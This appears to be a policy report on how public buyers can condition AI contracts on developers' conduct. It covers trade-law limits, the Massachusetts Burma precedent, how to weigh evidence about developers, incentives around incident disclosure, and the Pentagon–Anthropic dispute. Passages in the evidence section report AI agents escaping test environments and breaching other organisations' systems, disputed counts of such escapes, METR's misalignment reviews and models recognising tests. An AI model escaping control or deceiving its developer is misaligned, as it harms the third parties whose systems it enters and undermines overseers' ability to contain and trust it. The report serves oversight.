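Under Article X, specifications must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade, and where appropriate they should set performance requirements and follow international standards. Following international standards is difficult for AI because the standards are new. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate is weak evidence about a particular model. If the agency names a certificate at all, it should accept equivalent proof.

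The agency also must not take advice on a specification from a company with a commercial interest in the contract if doing so would shut out competitors. Few people outside the leading developers know how to test a large model for dangerous behaviour, so an agency may want to ask A for help. It could instead ask all likely bidders the same questions and publish the answers.

The GPA's list of possible award criteria is open-ended and includes quality, technical merit and environmental characteristics. It neither mentions nor excludes labour or human rights. The agency has to publish its criteria and their relative importance. Unlike the EU directive, the GPA doesn't expressly require each criterion to be linked to the subject matter, so the directive will usually limit an EU buyer more. Whether that buyer could award points for fairly paid data labelling, for example, would depend more on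 the EU's coffee case than on Article X of the GPA.

### The exceptions for security, morals and safety

A condition that breaks one of these rules may still be lawful under Article III. A party may take any action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests when it buys arms or makes a purchase "indispensable for national security". A defence ministry choosing a model for military planning could use this exception. A hospital buying a model to help with patient notes almost certainly couldn't, even if its government regarded AI in general as a security matter.

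The broader exceptions cover measures necessary to protect public morals, order or safety, and human life or health. Trade panels apply "necessary" strictly. They weigh the importance of the aim and how much the measure contributes to it, then ask whether a less restrictive measure would do as well. If the agency fears leaks of patient records, it will struggle to defend a ban on every developer that has ever had a leak when a test of the delivered model would reveal the risk.

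A buyer that wants to avoid complicity could rely on the public morals exception. The WTO's general agreement on trade in goods has the same exception, and in 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the EU's ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals, because many Europeans objected to how hunters killed the animals. The EU still lost, because its exemption for indigenous hunters treated countries unevenly without justification.

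Suppose a government refused to buy Grok because the service on X had made sexualised images of children. Testing the government's memo assistant would be a milder measure, but it wouldn't stop public money from going to the company, so the government could argue that refusal was necessary. That argument would fail if the government kept buying from another developer whose service had done the same, because measures under this exception must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where conditions are the same, or be disguised restrictions on trade.

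### The Massachusetts Burma law

The closest precedent for a conduct condition is a law Massachusetts passed in June 1996 to put pressure on the military government of Burma (Myanmar). The state kept a "restricted purchase list" of companies that did business there. The Federal Register describes the result as a 10 per cent price preference for companies not on the list. If a listed company bid $1 million, an unlisted company could win with a bid of up to $1.1 million. The law made exceptions for medical supplies and for essential purchases that would otherwise attract too little competition.

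Massachusetts was one of the states covered by the GPA. According to Public Citizen, it was covered because an earlier governor had sent a letter to the federal trade office during negotiations, without consulting the legislature. A state official drafting an AI condition today could easily be just as unaware of the obligation.

The EU sent a diplomatic protest in January 1997. Multinational Monitor (1997) quotes its complaint that the law let the state award contracts on "political instead of economic considerations". The EU and Japan each asked for formal consultations that summer (DS88 and DS95). In its request, the Government of Japan objected that Massachusetts refused companies solely because they were in Myanmar or did business there. *Massachusetts Burma Sanctions Law for WTO Panel* (Raghavan, 1998) reports that the talks failed and that the WTO sent the complaints to a panel on 21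 October 1998.

The main complaint against the Massachusetts law was that its condition was unrelated to a supplier's capability. The GPA already limited conditions for taking part to those essential to that capability, and selling in Burma has no bearing on whether a company can supply a Massachusetts office with computers. Massachusetts could say that it treated everyone alike, because the law listed American companies as well as foreign ones, but that would not have answered this complaint.

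The WTO panel never decided whether the Massachusetts law complied with the GPA. The National Foreign Trade Council, an association of American exporters, had sued Massachusetts, and on 4 November 1998 a US federal judge struck the law down. The EU and Japan then asked the panel to suspend its work. A WTO panel's authority lapses after 12 months' suspension, and this panel's lapsed in February 2000. The complaints ended because the domestic case had given the EU and Japan what they wanted, so the lapse is not evidence that the law complied.

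Massachusetts appealed to the Supreme Court and lost again in June 2000. The federal government argued against the state in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance*. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the justices unanimously held that the law conflicted with a federal statute on Burma that Congress had passed three months after the state acted. Congress had given the president control over sanctions, limited them mostly to new investment by Americans, and told him to work with other countries. Massachusetts had penalised a much wider range of business, left the president unable to lift its penalties, and drawn the country into a dispute with allies he was supposed to win over. The Court treated the WTO complaints as evidence of that harm.

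Spiro (2000) pointed out in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law* that the ruling rested on narrow grounds. Like *Gould*, it depended on a federal statute. The justices didn't decide whether the Constitution alone would have stopped Massachusetts, so a state can't assume a similar condition is safe just because Congress hasn't legislated on the subject.

The older text of the GPA gave bankruptcy and false declarations as examples of grounds for exclusion. The revised text, in force since 2014, adds professional misconduct and a lack of commercial integrity. *The Revised WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (2018)* argues that concerns about governance run through the whole revision. A condition about a company's own misconduct therefore has a firmer basis than it would have had in 1998, but the revision adds much less support for a condition like the one in Massachusetts, which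 applied to companies that had done nothing improper.

### What a company did and where it trades

Massachusetts counted a company's presence in Burma against it, almost regardless of what the company did there. A company had to leave the country to get off the state's list. A hotel chain could be on the same list as an oil company in partnership with the regime.

A condition on a company's own conduct works differently. The Norwegian Council on Ethics objected to the surveillance software that Cognyte tailored to states known for abuse. Another company could sell accounting software to the same states without drawing that objection. Cognyte could also have changed its practices and kept most of its customers.

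Whether a condition targets misconduct or a place of business matters legally, because misconduct can reflect on a supplier's integrity and a place of business seldom does. It also matters diplomatically, because a government that refuses everyone who trades with a certain country is conducting foreign policy towards that country, and companies from the government's allies will bear much of the cost.

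If an agency excludes developers that sell facial recognition to police who persecute minorities, but looks only for sales to one country, it is in effect applying a country rule, even though the condition is worded as a rule about conduct. The condition should describe the act, and the agency should consider evidence about any country, including its own allies.

National legislatures can still choose a narrow rule that names a country. The Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 bars American federal agencies from buying from companies that export certain censorship and surveillance technology to Iran. It doesn't affect companies that sell food or medicine there. Congress saw the possible conflict with trade agreements and let the president exempt products from trading partners such as GPA members. A city or a hospital has no comparable way to negotiate with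 foreign governments if its condition offends them.

### Bidders without a trade agreement

The GPA gives no rights to companies from countries that haven't joined. The EU's Court of Justice spelled out what this means for the EU in *Kolin* in October 2024. A Turkish construction company had lost a Croatian railway contract and complained that the buyer had let the winner correct its documents late. The Court held that companies from countries without an agreement guaranteeing equal and reciprocal access can't claim equal treatment under EU procurement law. Only the EU may make general rules about their access. Where it has made none, each buyer decides whether to admit them and may take their different legal position into account when comparing bids.

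In March 2025 the Court applied the same reasoning to a Chinese train maker in a Romanian tender. Chinese AI developers are in the same position, and for now Indian ones are too. Gide's *EU agreements with third countries in matters of public procurement* (2026) leaves India off its list because the trade deal the EU recently negotiated with India has no procurement commitments.

An EU health agency could therefore use *Kolin* to turn away a Chinese developer without proving misconduct, while an American developer with the same record could insist on the full procedure. But a refusal based on origin gives the developer no reason to behave better, and the agency shouldn't describe it as a judgement of conduct. If the agency does admit Chinese developers, it would be sensible to ask them the same safety questions as everyone else.

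*Kolin* also doesn't solve the problem of bidder C. If C is a European company using a Chinese developer's open-weight model, it keeps its own right to equal treatment, so the agency would have to justify its objection to the model through the specification, the award criteria or a separate security rule.

Some governments have promised to go further than the EU. According to Djaghe's *US Reciprocal Trade Framework Agreements*, Taiwan agreed with the United States in February 2026 to keep goods and services from most countries without procurement agreements out of the central government purchases it has opened to trading partners. A buyer under such a commitment may have to refuse a developer with an excellent safety record because of its home country.

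### Retaliation without a lawsuit

A condition that would survive a WTO case can still provoke a foreign government. Under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, the United States can impose tariffs on countries whose practices it finds "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". A practice can be unreasonable under that law without breaching any agreement. The WTO is also a weaker alternative to such tariffs than it was. Its Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

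The American government has repeatedly threatened trade action over European technology rules. In September 2025, after the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a Section 301 case. That December, the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral.

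US pressure on the EU grew in 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, 25 American lawmakers asked him to open trade investigations into the EU's digital policies (Foo 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google another €890 million, and the next day Trump announced an investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

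The American government has also used the courts. In September 2026 it announced that it would join Elon Musk's challenge to a €120 million EU fine on X for breaking transparency rules, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. If the court overturns the fine, a buyer that cited it as its only evidence against xAI would lose the basis for its decision, so buyers should record the underlying facts too.

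Governments also retaliate through procurement. In 2025 Ontario banned its public bodies from buying from American businesses in response to tariffs. When the United States complained to the GPA's committee, Canada replied that such decisions belonged to its provinces. In September 2026 Trump ordered his administration to remove Canadian products from a purchasing programme worth more than $50 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump orders $50 billion federal contracting block on Canadian goods*. *Trump Signs Memo on Canadian Goods in Federal Procurement* (Edwards, 2026) describes a memorandum the next day that widened the search for Canadian items to federal civilian purchasing generally. Both countries belong to the GPA, which didn't prevent any of this. A White House report in April 2025 had already recommended that the United States renegotiate the agreement or,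 failing that, withdraw, as Djaghe reported.

None of these disputes began because a public buyer refused an AI developer over its conduct. The European cases concerned taxes and large fines, and a single hospital tender would attract much less attention. A national debarment of a leading American developer might attract as much, given how strongly the American government objected when Norway's fund sold its shares in Caterpillar. Any retaliatory tariffs would fall on exporters who have nothing to do with AI. A health agency can't sensibly weigh that cost, so a ministry should consider it when approving the general rule. Buyers should then apply the rule to a developer from a powerful country as they would to any other, since an unexplained exception would help the next developer argue that its own exclusion was arbitrary.

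### A drafting checklist

Before it publishes a tender, a buyer could check its condition as follows.

- Confirm whether the GPA or another trade agreement covers the buyer, the service and the full value of the contract, including options.
- Decide whether the condition governs who may bid, excludes a supplier, describes the product or earns points, because different rules apply to each.
- Describe the conduct without naming a country, a nationality or an owner.
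- Accept evidence from any country, and equivalent tests or certificates.
- Remove any requirement to invest, hire or build something locally.
- Publish the condition with its weight, and apply it to domestic bidders too.
- If the condition needs an exception for safety or morals, write down the milder measures considered and why they wouldn't achieve the aim.

The health agency's condition on testing could read like this:

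> Bidders must supply the results of tests for leaks of personal data and for dangerous medical advice, run on the model version they will deliver. They must also list the known serious faults in that version, regardless of the country or service in which they appeared, and the corrections made. The agency will accept results from any competent tester. This criterion carries 20 of 100 points.

This condition would probably comply with trade agreements. It covers conduct elsewhere, such as a fault in a consumer app abroad, but only when that conduct involves the model the agency will use. A foreign developer can meet it as easily as a local one, and a developer with an imperfect record can still win the contract.

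The following condition would probably fail:

> The agency will not buy from any company that supplies AI to a public body in Country X, or from any company in the same group. Bidders must also operate a safety laboratory in the agency's country.

Like the Massachusetts law, the first sentence penalises a company for where it or a related company does business. It excludes a developer that sells a spelling tool to X's schools, even though that sale doesn't affect its ability to run a medical assistant. The second sentence imposes an offset. If the agency is concerned that a developer helped X's police persecute people, it should delete both sentences and rely on the professional misconduct ground, with evidence of what the developer built, for whom, and what it knew at the time.

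## Gathering and weighing the evidence

Buyers usually have to assess for themselves the evidence of what a developer built and what it knew at the time. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. By early December a health agency running a tender could read the companies' own accounts, several outside reviews, a state's lawsuit and extensive press coverage, but the lawsuit had not reached judgment. If either company were bidding, the agency would have to decide which of these sources it could rely on, and for what.

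### Ranking the sources

A source deserves more trust if whoever produced it could compel the developer to hand over documents, if the developer had a chance to reply, and if someone other than the accuser reached the conclusion. A final court judgment usually meets all three tests, while a newspaper story may meet only the second. The sources below are ordered by how far a buyer can rely on them without doing its own checking.

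| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Final court judgment | What the company did, and that it broke the law | Whether the company has changed, and whether the fault affects the product on offer |
| 2. Regulator's decision | The same, as long as it survives any appeal | The same |
| 3. Independent evaluation | What competent outsiders concluded about particular models or practices | Whatever the developer withheld, and later models |
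| 4. Developer's own safety framework and incident reports | What it has promised, and facts that count against it | Whether it keeps its promises, and what it left out |
| 5. Lawsuit or open investigation | That an authority takes the matter seriously | Whether the accusation is true, and whether the conduct was unlawful |
| 6. Rating | How a company's disclosures compare with its rivals' | How good its practices are |
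| 7. Press or campaign report | Where to look | Its accuracy, until the buyer sees the documents or asks the developer |

Even the best sources have gaps. A court may take years to rule, and the developer may replace its model several times in the meantime. Many cases end in settlements without an admission of wrongdoing, and an innocent company may pay to avoid a trial. An acquittal doesn't clear a developer for procurement purposes, because a criminal court acquits whenever it has a reasonable doubt, even if the accusation is more likely than not to be true. A court can also overturn a regulator's decision on appeal, as X hopes will happen with its €120 million EU fine.

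### Lawsuits and open investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, and seeks court orders, repayment and penalties of $2,500 for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

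The claims in this complaint vary in strength, so a buyer should weigh them separately. OpenAI had already admitted in August that experimental models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the buyer can treat that as established. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", but OpenAI can contest that argument in court.

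According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but had told the public about only 27. If this is true, it matters to anyone who relies on OpenAI's disclosures. But the two totals may use different definitions of an incident, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep some details private. The agency could ask OpenAI for its own total, the definition it used and the reason for any gap.

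The company's own account also needs careful reading. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a buyer that read only OpenAI's statement could easily conclude that nobody's data was involved.

The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The subpoena let the state demand documents before it sued, so its complaint is better informed than most journalism, but it is still one side's account. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in 2026, and his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that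 the company concealed the risks of ChatGPT from consumers, including children. The two suits mostly concern different conduct, so they do little to corroborate each other. Both attorneys general are elected, and a suit against a famous company wins attention whether or not it succeeds.

The European Union's case is at an earlier stage. *Bloomberg* reported on 4 December that the European Commission might open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies. A planned investigation is evidence of little more than the Commission's concern.

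Even a full investigation might not answer the agency's question. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during tests. If the Commission dropped the case for that reason, it would have decided that the Act doesn't apply, but not how carefully the companies ran their tests. A buyer should therefore record both how and why a case ended.

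### Independent evaluations

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published several reviews of Anthropic that show how much an outside evaluation depends on its terms. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

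A headline such as "evaluator agrees risk is low" would be true but would mislead a buyer signing a four-year contract. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the conclusion might not hold for the next model. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

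METR had much more access for its next assessments, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the redactions, so a buyer can rely on METR's judgement but can't check most of the evidence behind it.

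Outside review can still correct a developer's view of itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report.

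Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, saying METR has too few people and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold the company's shares, and announces that a METR team will have access similar to an employee's and will publish its results.

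METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, as Gyges points out, but a public buyer can refuse the contract. The buyer needs an evaluator willing to publish unwelcome conclusions, and METR has published some. The social ties between METR and Anthropic are still a reason to want a second evaluator, particularly where the conclusion depends on evidence that outsiders can't see.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make claims about this in a form that others can cleanly verify. This limits what an honest auditor can conclude. The health agency is better off than a regulator here, since its main worries are leaks of patient data and dangerous medical advice, and an evaluator can test for both. The agency should give most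 weight to evaluations on those subjects and treat a favourable opinion about loss of control as informed judgement.

Before relying on any evaluation, the agency could ask which model version the evaluator examined, what the evaluator could see, who paid, and who could block or edit the result.

### What developers publish about themselves

A safety framework shows what a developer has promised, so a buyer can hold the developer to it. Incident reports and risk reports are more informative, especially when they include facts the developer would rather not publish. Companies seldom invent failures, so a buyer can usually accept an admission without further proof, but reassuring claims need support from other sources.

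Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that several kinds of catastrophic harm are unlikely, then gives reasons for doubt, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in one safeguard that it had missed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among other items, an instance of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

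These disclosures count both against a company and in its favour. The eleven-month gap is evidence of weak monitoring, because a careful company should have noticed sooner, but the decision to publish it is evidence of candour. A buyer should weigh the two separately, since a company can have poor monitoring and an honest culture, or the reverse.

A buyer can learn as much from when a company discloses an incident as from what it discloses. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about one incident for many months before anyone announced it. A buyer could ask every bidder when each serious incident happened, when the company found out, and when it told the people affected. Those dates are easier to compare than descriptions of a safety culture.

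### Ratings, journalism and campaigns

The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. For the summer 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, and the best overall grade was a C+. The Index is useful for finding evidence because it collects what each company has published and gives reasons for each grade.

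The panel's letter grade is weak proof. The panel works mainly from public material and companies' answers to a survey, so bidder B, which has published nothing, would score badly even if its engineers were excellent. The grade also mixes subjects that matter to the agency with others that don't, such as a company's plans for systems far more capable than any on sale. A European buyer would also have a legal problem, because award criteria must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, and a grade for the whole company is not.

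Press and campaign reports rank lowest as evidence because nobody can compel the developer to answer a journalist, but many cases start with them. They rank higher when they include documents. For example, Amnesty's documents on payments to Verint were better evidence against Cognyte than several of the other allegations.

The number of reports means little if they share an origin. An agency could collect a dozen articles about the planned EU investigations, all repeating *Bloomberg*'s unnamed sources. Likewise, every article that gives the figure of 80 incidents takes it from California's complaint. An official who lists each claim with its original source will notice this quickly.

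### How sure a buyer has to be

After ranking the evidence, the agency must decide how much is enough. American debarment usually requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact is more probably true than not. European law sets no such standard for professional misconduct and leaves each buyer to give its own reasoned assessment, so two careful buyers could reach different results from the same evidence.

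The World Bank uses a fixed standard of evidence and a two-stage process to police contracts paid for with its loans. Its investigators send their case to a suspension and debarment officer, who works separately from them. The officer decides whether the evidence is enough to support a reasonable belief that the company probably engaged in fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction. If so, the officer sends the company the accusations, the evidence and a proposed sanction, and usually suspends it from new Bank-financed contracts in the meantime.

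The company then has 30 days to offer the officer an explanation and 90 days to take the case to the Sanctions Board, whose members come from outside the Bank. If it doesn't contest the case, the proposed sanction takes effect. Otherwise, the Board considers the case afresh and decides whether it is "more likely than not" that the company did what the investigators allege. The Bank defines that phrase as a preponderance of the evidence, the same standard as in American debarment.

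The Bank's process takes few resources when a company has no real defence and gives the company a full hearing when it has one. The Bank also treats obstruction, such as destroying documents or lying to investigators, as separate misconduct, which reduces the benefit of hiding the original offence. But the process covers only conduct connected with projects the Bank finances, so it would not consider how a developer treated a private customer.

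Under a 2010 agreement, five development banks generally enforce one another's debarments of more than a year. They could agree to this because they define misconduct the same way, apply a similar standard of proof, and separate investigators from decision-makers. Governments would need to settle the same points before sharing findings about AI developers, and a European buyer would still have to make its own assessment.

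### Matching the standard to the consequence

A mild measure needs less proof than a severe one. Suppose weak safety practices raise the chance of a 50-million-euro data breach by 10 percentage points. A weak developer then costs the health agency an expected 5 million euros more than a strong one. If excluding a bidder adds 2 million euros to the price, and the replacement is sound, exclusion is worthwhile once the chance that the bidder is weak exceeds 40 per cent. An extra test that costs 100,000 euros and would reveal the weakness in time is worthwhile once that chance exceeds 2 per cent.

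The calculation omits the harm to a developer that is wrongly excluded. The developer loses the contract and perhaps its reputation, and other buyers may copy the decision. Public law also expects an authority to show that a company did something before treating it as a wrongdoer, and a 40 per cent chance that it did is not enough. The standards below account for both points.

| Consequence | Proposed standard | Evidence that would be enough |
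|---|---|---|
| A question or an extra test | A credible report | A news story about the model on offer |
| Fewer points | The bidder has failed to supply what the published criterion asks for | Missing or poor test results |
| Temporary suspension of a service in use | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious fault, with an early review | The developer's own notice of a fault it hasn't fixed |
| Exclusion from one tender | More likely than not, after hearing the company | Admitted facts, or documents showing that it hid a fault |
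| Debarment | More likely than not, in the view of somebody other than the investigator, with a right of appeal | A regulator's final decision, or documents that the company has had a full chance to contest |

Debarment does not necessarily need a higher standard of proof than exclusion, even though it is the harshest measure and an error costs the company years of business. A standard close to criminal proof would mostly protect the developers that are best at keeping documents private, since a buyer can't search their offices. A separate decision-maker and an appeal reduce errors without favoring those developers.

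The standard should apply to each fact the decision depends on. If the agency's reason is complicity, it has to show that the developer probably did the act and probably knew enough to be responsible for it. For a protective exclusion, the agency also has to judge what the proven facts imply about future risk, as Norway's Council on Ethics does.

### The disclosure trap

If bidder A has published two incidents and bidder B has published none, an official who counts known incidents will prefer B, which may be the riskier company.

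Suppose that 30 per cent of developers have weak safety practices, and that 60 per cent of strong developers publish incident reports but only 30 per cent of weak ones do. Of 100 developers, 42 of the 70 strong ones and 9 of the 30 weak ones publish. About 18 per cent of those that publish are therefore weak (9 of 51), compared with about 43 per cent of those that do not (21 of 49). If A publishes and B does not, the agency should think A less likely than B to have weak practices, even before reading A's reports.

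The result depends on who publishes. The table keeps the 30 per cent starting figure and varies the rest.

| Situation | Strong developers that publish | Weak developers that publish | Chance of weakness after a report | Chance of weakness after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 60% | 30% | 18% | 43% |
| Weak developers are almost as open | 60% | 50% | 26% | 35% |
| Buyers have punished publication, so both groups publish a third as often | 20% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
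| Victims and journalists force weak developers to publish | 40% | 60% | 39% | 22% |
| The law requires reports and everyone complies | 50% | 90% | 44% | 8% |

If weak developers publish more often than strong ones, the direction reverses, and a published report makes it more likely that a developer is weak. The share of weak developers in the industry changes the size of the figures but not the direction. If only 10 per cent were weak, the starting assumptions would put the chance that a developer is weak at about 5 per cent after a report and 16 per cent after silence.

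The third row shows how a buyer can weaken its own evidence. If agencies exclude companies for publishing, a report remains as good a sign as before, but only 17 of the 100 developers still publish one. The buyer can then learn almost nothing from the absence of a report, because nearly all developers have stopped publishing or never did.

In the last two rows, a report counts against a developer because strong companies have fewer incidents to report and weak companies can't hide theirs. An agency therefore has to find out why a developer published a report. The first row fits better if A found both faults itself and announced them unprompted, and the fourth fits better if a victim exposed them and A published a week later.

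These percentages describe groups of developers, so they can't justify excluding B. The 43 per cent is above the 40 per cent at which exclusion would be worthwhile on financial grounds alone, but it isn't evidence that B did anything. Even if 80 per cent of silent developers were weak, B could be in the other 20 per cent, and it would have no way to rebut an accusation based only on what similar companies are like.

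The agency can learn much more by putting the same confidential questions about incidents to every bidder. Suppose 95 per cent of strong developers answer them properly but only half of weak ones do. Of the 49 silent developers, about 27 strong and 10 or 11 weak ones would answer, so if B answers, the chance that it is weak falls to 28 per cent. If B refuses, the chance rises to 88 per cent, because hardly any strong developer would refuse. A refusal is also B's own act, so the agency can record it, score it and give it as a reason.

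The agency could give no points for having few incidents and instead base the score on how quickly the company found each fault, whom it told and whether an outside test confirmed the repair. Bidder A would then earn points for a good response and lose them for a slow one. Neither bidder would gain by leaving an incident out, and a bidder that gave a false answer could be excluded for misleading the agency.

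### When disclosure is compulsory

California has begun to replace voluntary disclosure with legal duties. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers that train the largest models. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

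If B is large enough for the law to apply, its lack of a framework may be a breach, and the agency can ask B to explain it. If B is smaller, its silence is lawful and the earlier calculation applies.

Incident reports are less useful to buyers than frameworks, because the reports go to the state and are exempt from public records requests. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only in limited circumstances. A developer whose agents broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone could argue that it had nothing to report. Governor Newsom of California seems to have seen the same gap. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, he asked for advice on widening the definition to cover the incidents that developers had recently disclosed.

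Even a wide duty works only if companies comply. In the last row of the table, 90 per cent of weak developers had an incident and all of them reported it. If more than four in nine of those developers hid their incidents, silence would again be a worse sign than a report. Somebody has to check compliance, and two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 are meant to provide the checkers. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

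Neither will help the agency with a tender in December 2026. Newsom's order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete the first steps on the register. The laws also do not impose a general requirement for independent checks. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, only recommends making companies undergo independent testing and widening incident reporting. Illinois has gone further, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires major developers to have an independent audit every year.

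A register will show an agency that an auditor met certain standards, which partly answers Gyges's objection about METR. The agency would still need the audit report to see what the auditor examined.

A buyer outside the United States has no power under any of these laws, but it can use the documents companies produce to comply with them. The health agency could ask each bidder for the framework it published under SB 53, any incident reports it filed about the model on offer, and its latest independent audit, with security details removed. A company that has already written these documents for a regulator can supply them with little extra work. The agency should let smaller developers without such duties answer the same questions in their own format, so that the request does not favour the largest companies.

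## Preventing political use of the power

Officials who can exclude a developer over its conduct can also use that power to punish a critic, or decline to use it to protect a company they favour. Two American cases from February 2026 raise these concerns. On 2 February, advocacy groups asked the White House budget office for the third time to suspend Grok, but federal sales continued. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, a day after its developer, Anthropic, publicly refused a contract term that the Pentagon wanted.

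### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. Lin writes that, with both limits in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

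That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the military decides how to fight within the law and that no supplier should have a veto. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that buying from a company endangers government systems. Hegseth also raised the almost opposite possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to provide Claude without the limits.

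Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told all agencies to drop it. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Officials wrote the justification afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, dated his four-page risk memo 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

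Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code lets him keep a supplier out of national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage information technology, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Both require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lawfare, a website on national security law, identified only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

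Anthropic had to sue twice, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviews decisions under the 2018 Act.

### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Her best evidence was Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, rose again when it sought an approval role in military operations, and became unacceptable as the company acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought the Pentagon would probably have dealt quietly with a company that held the same position in private.

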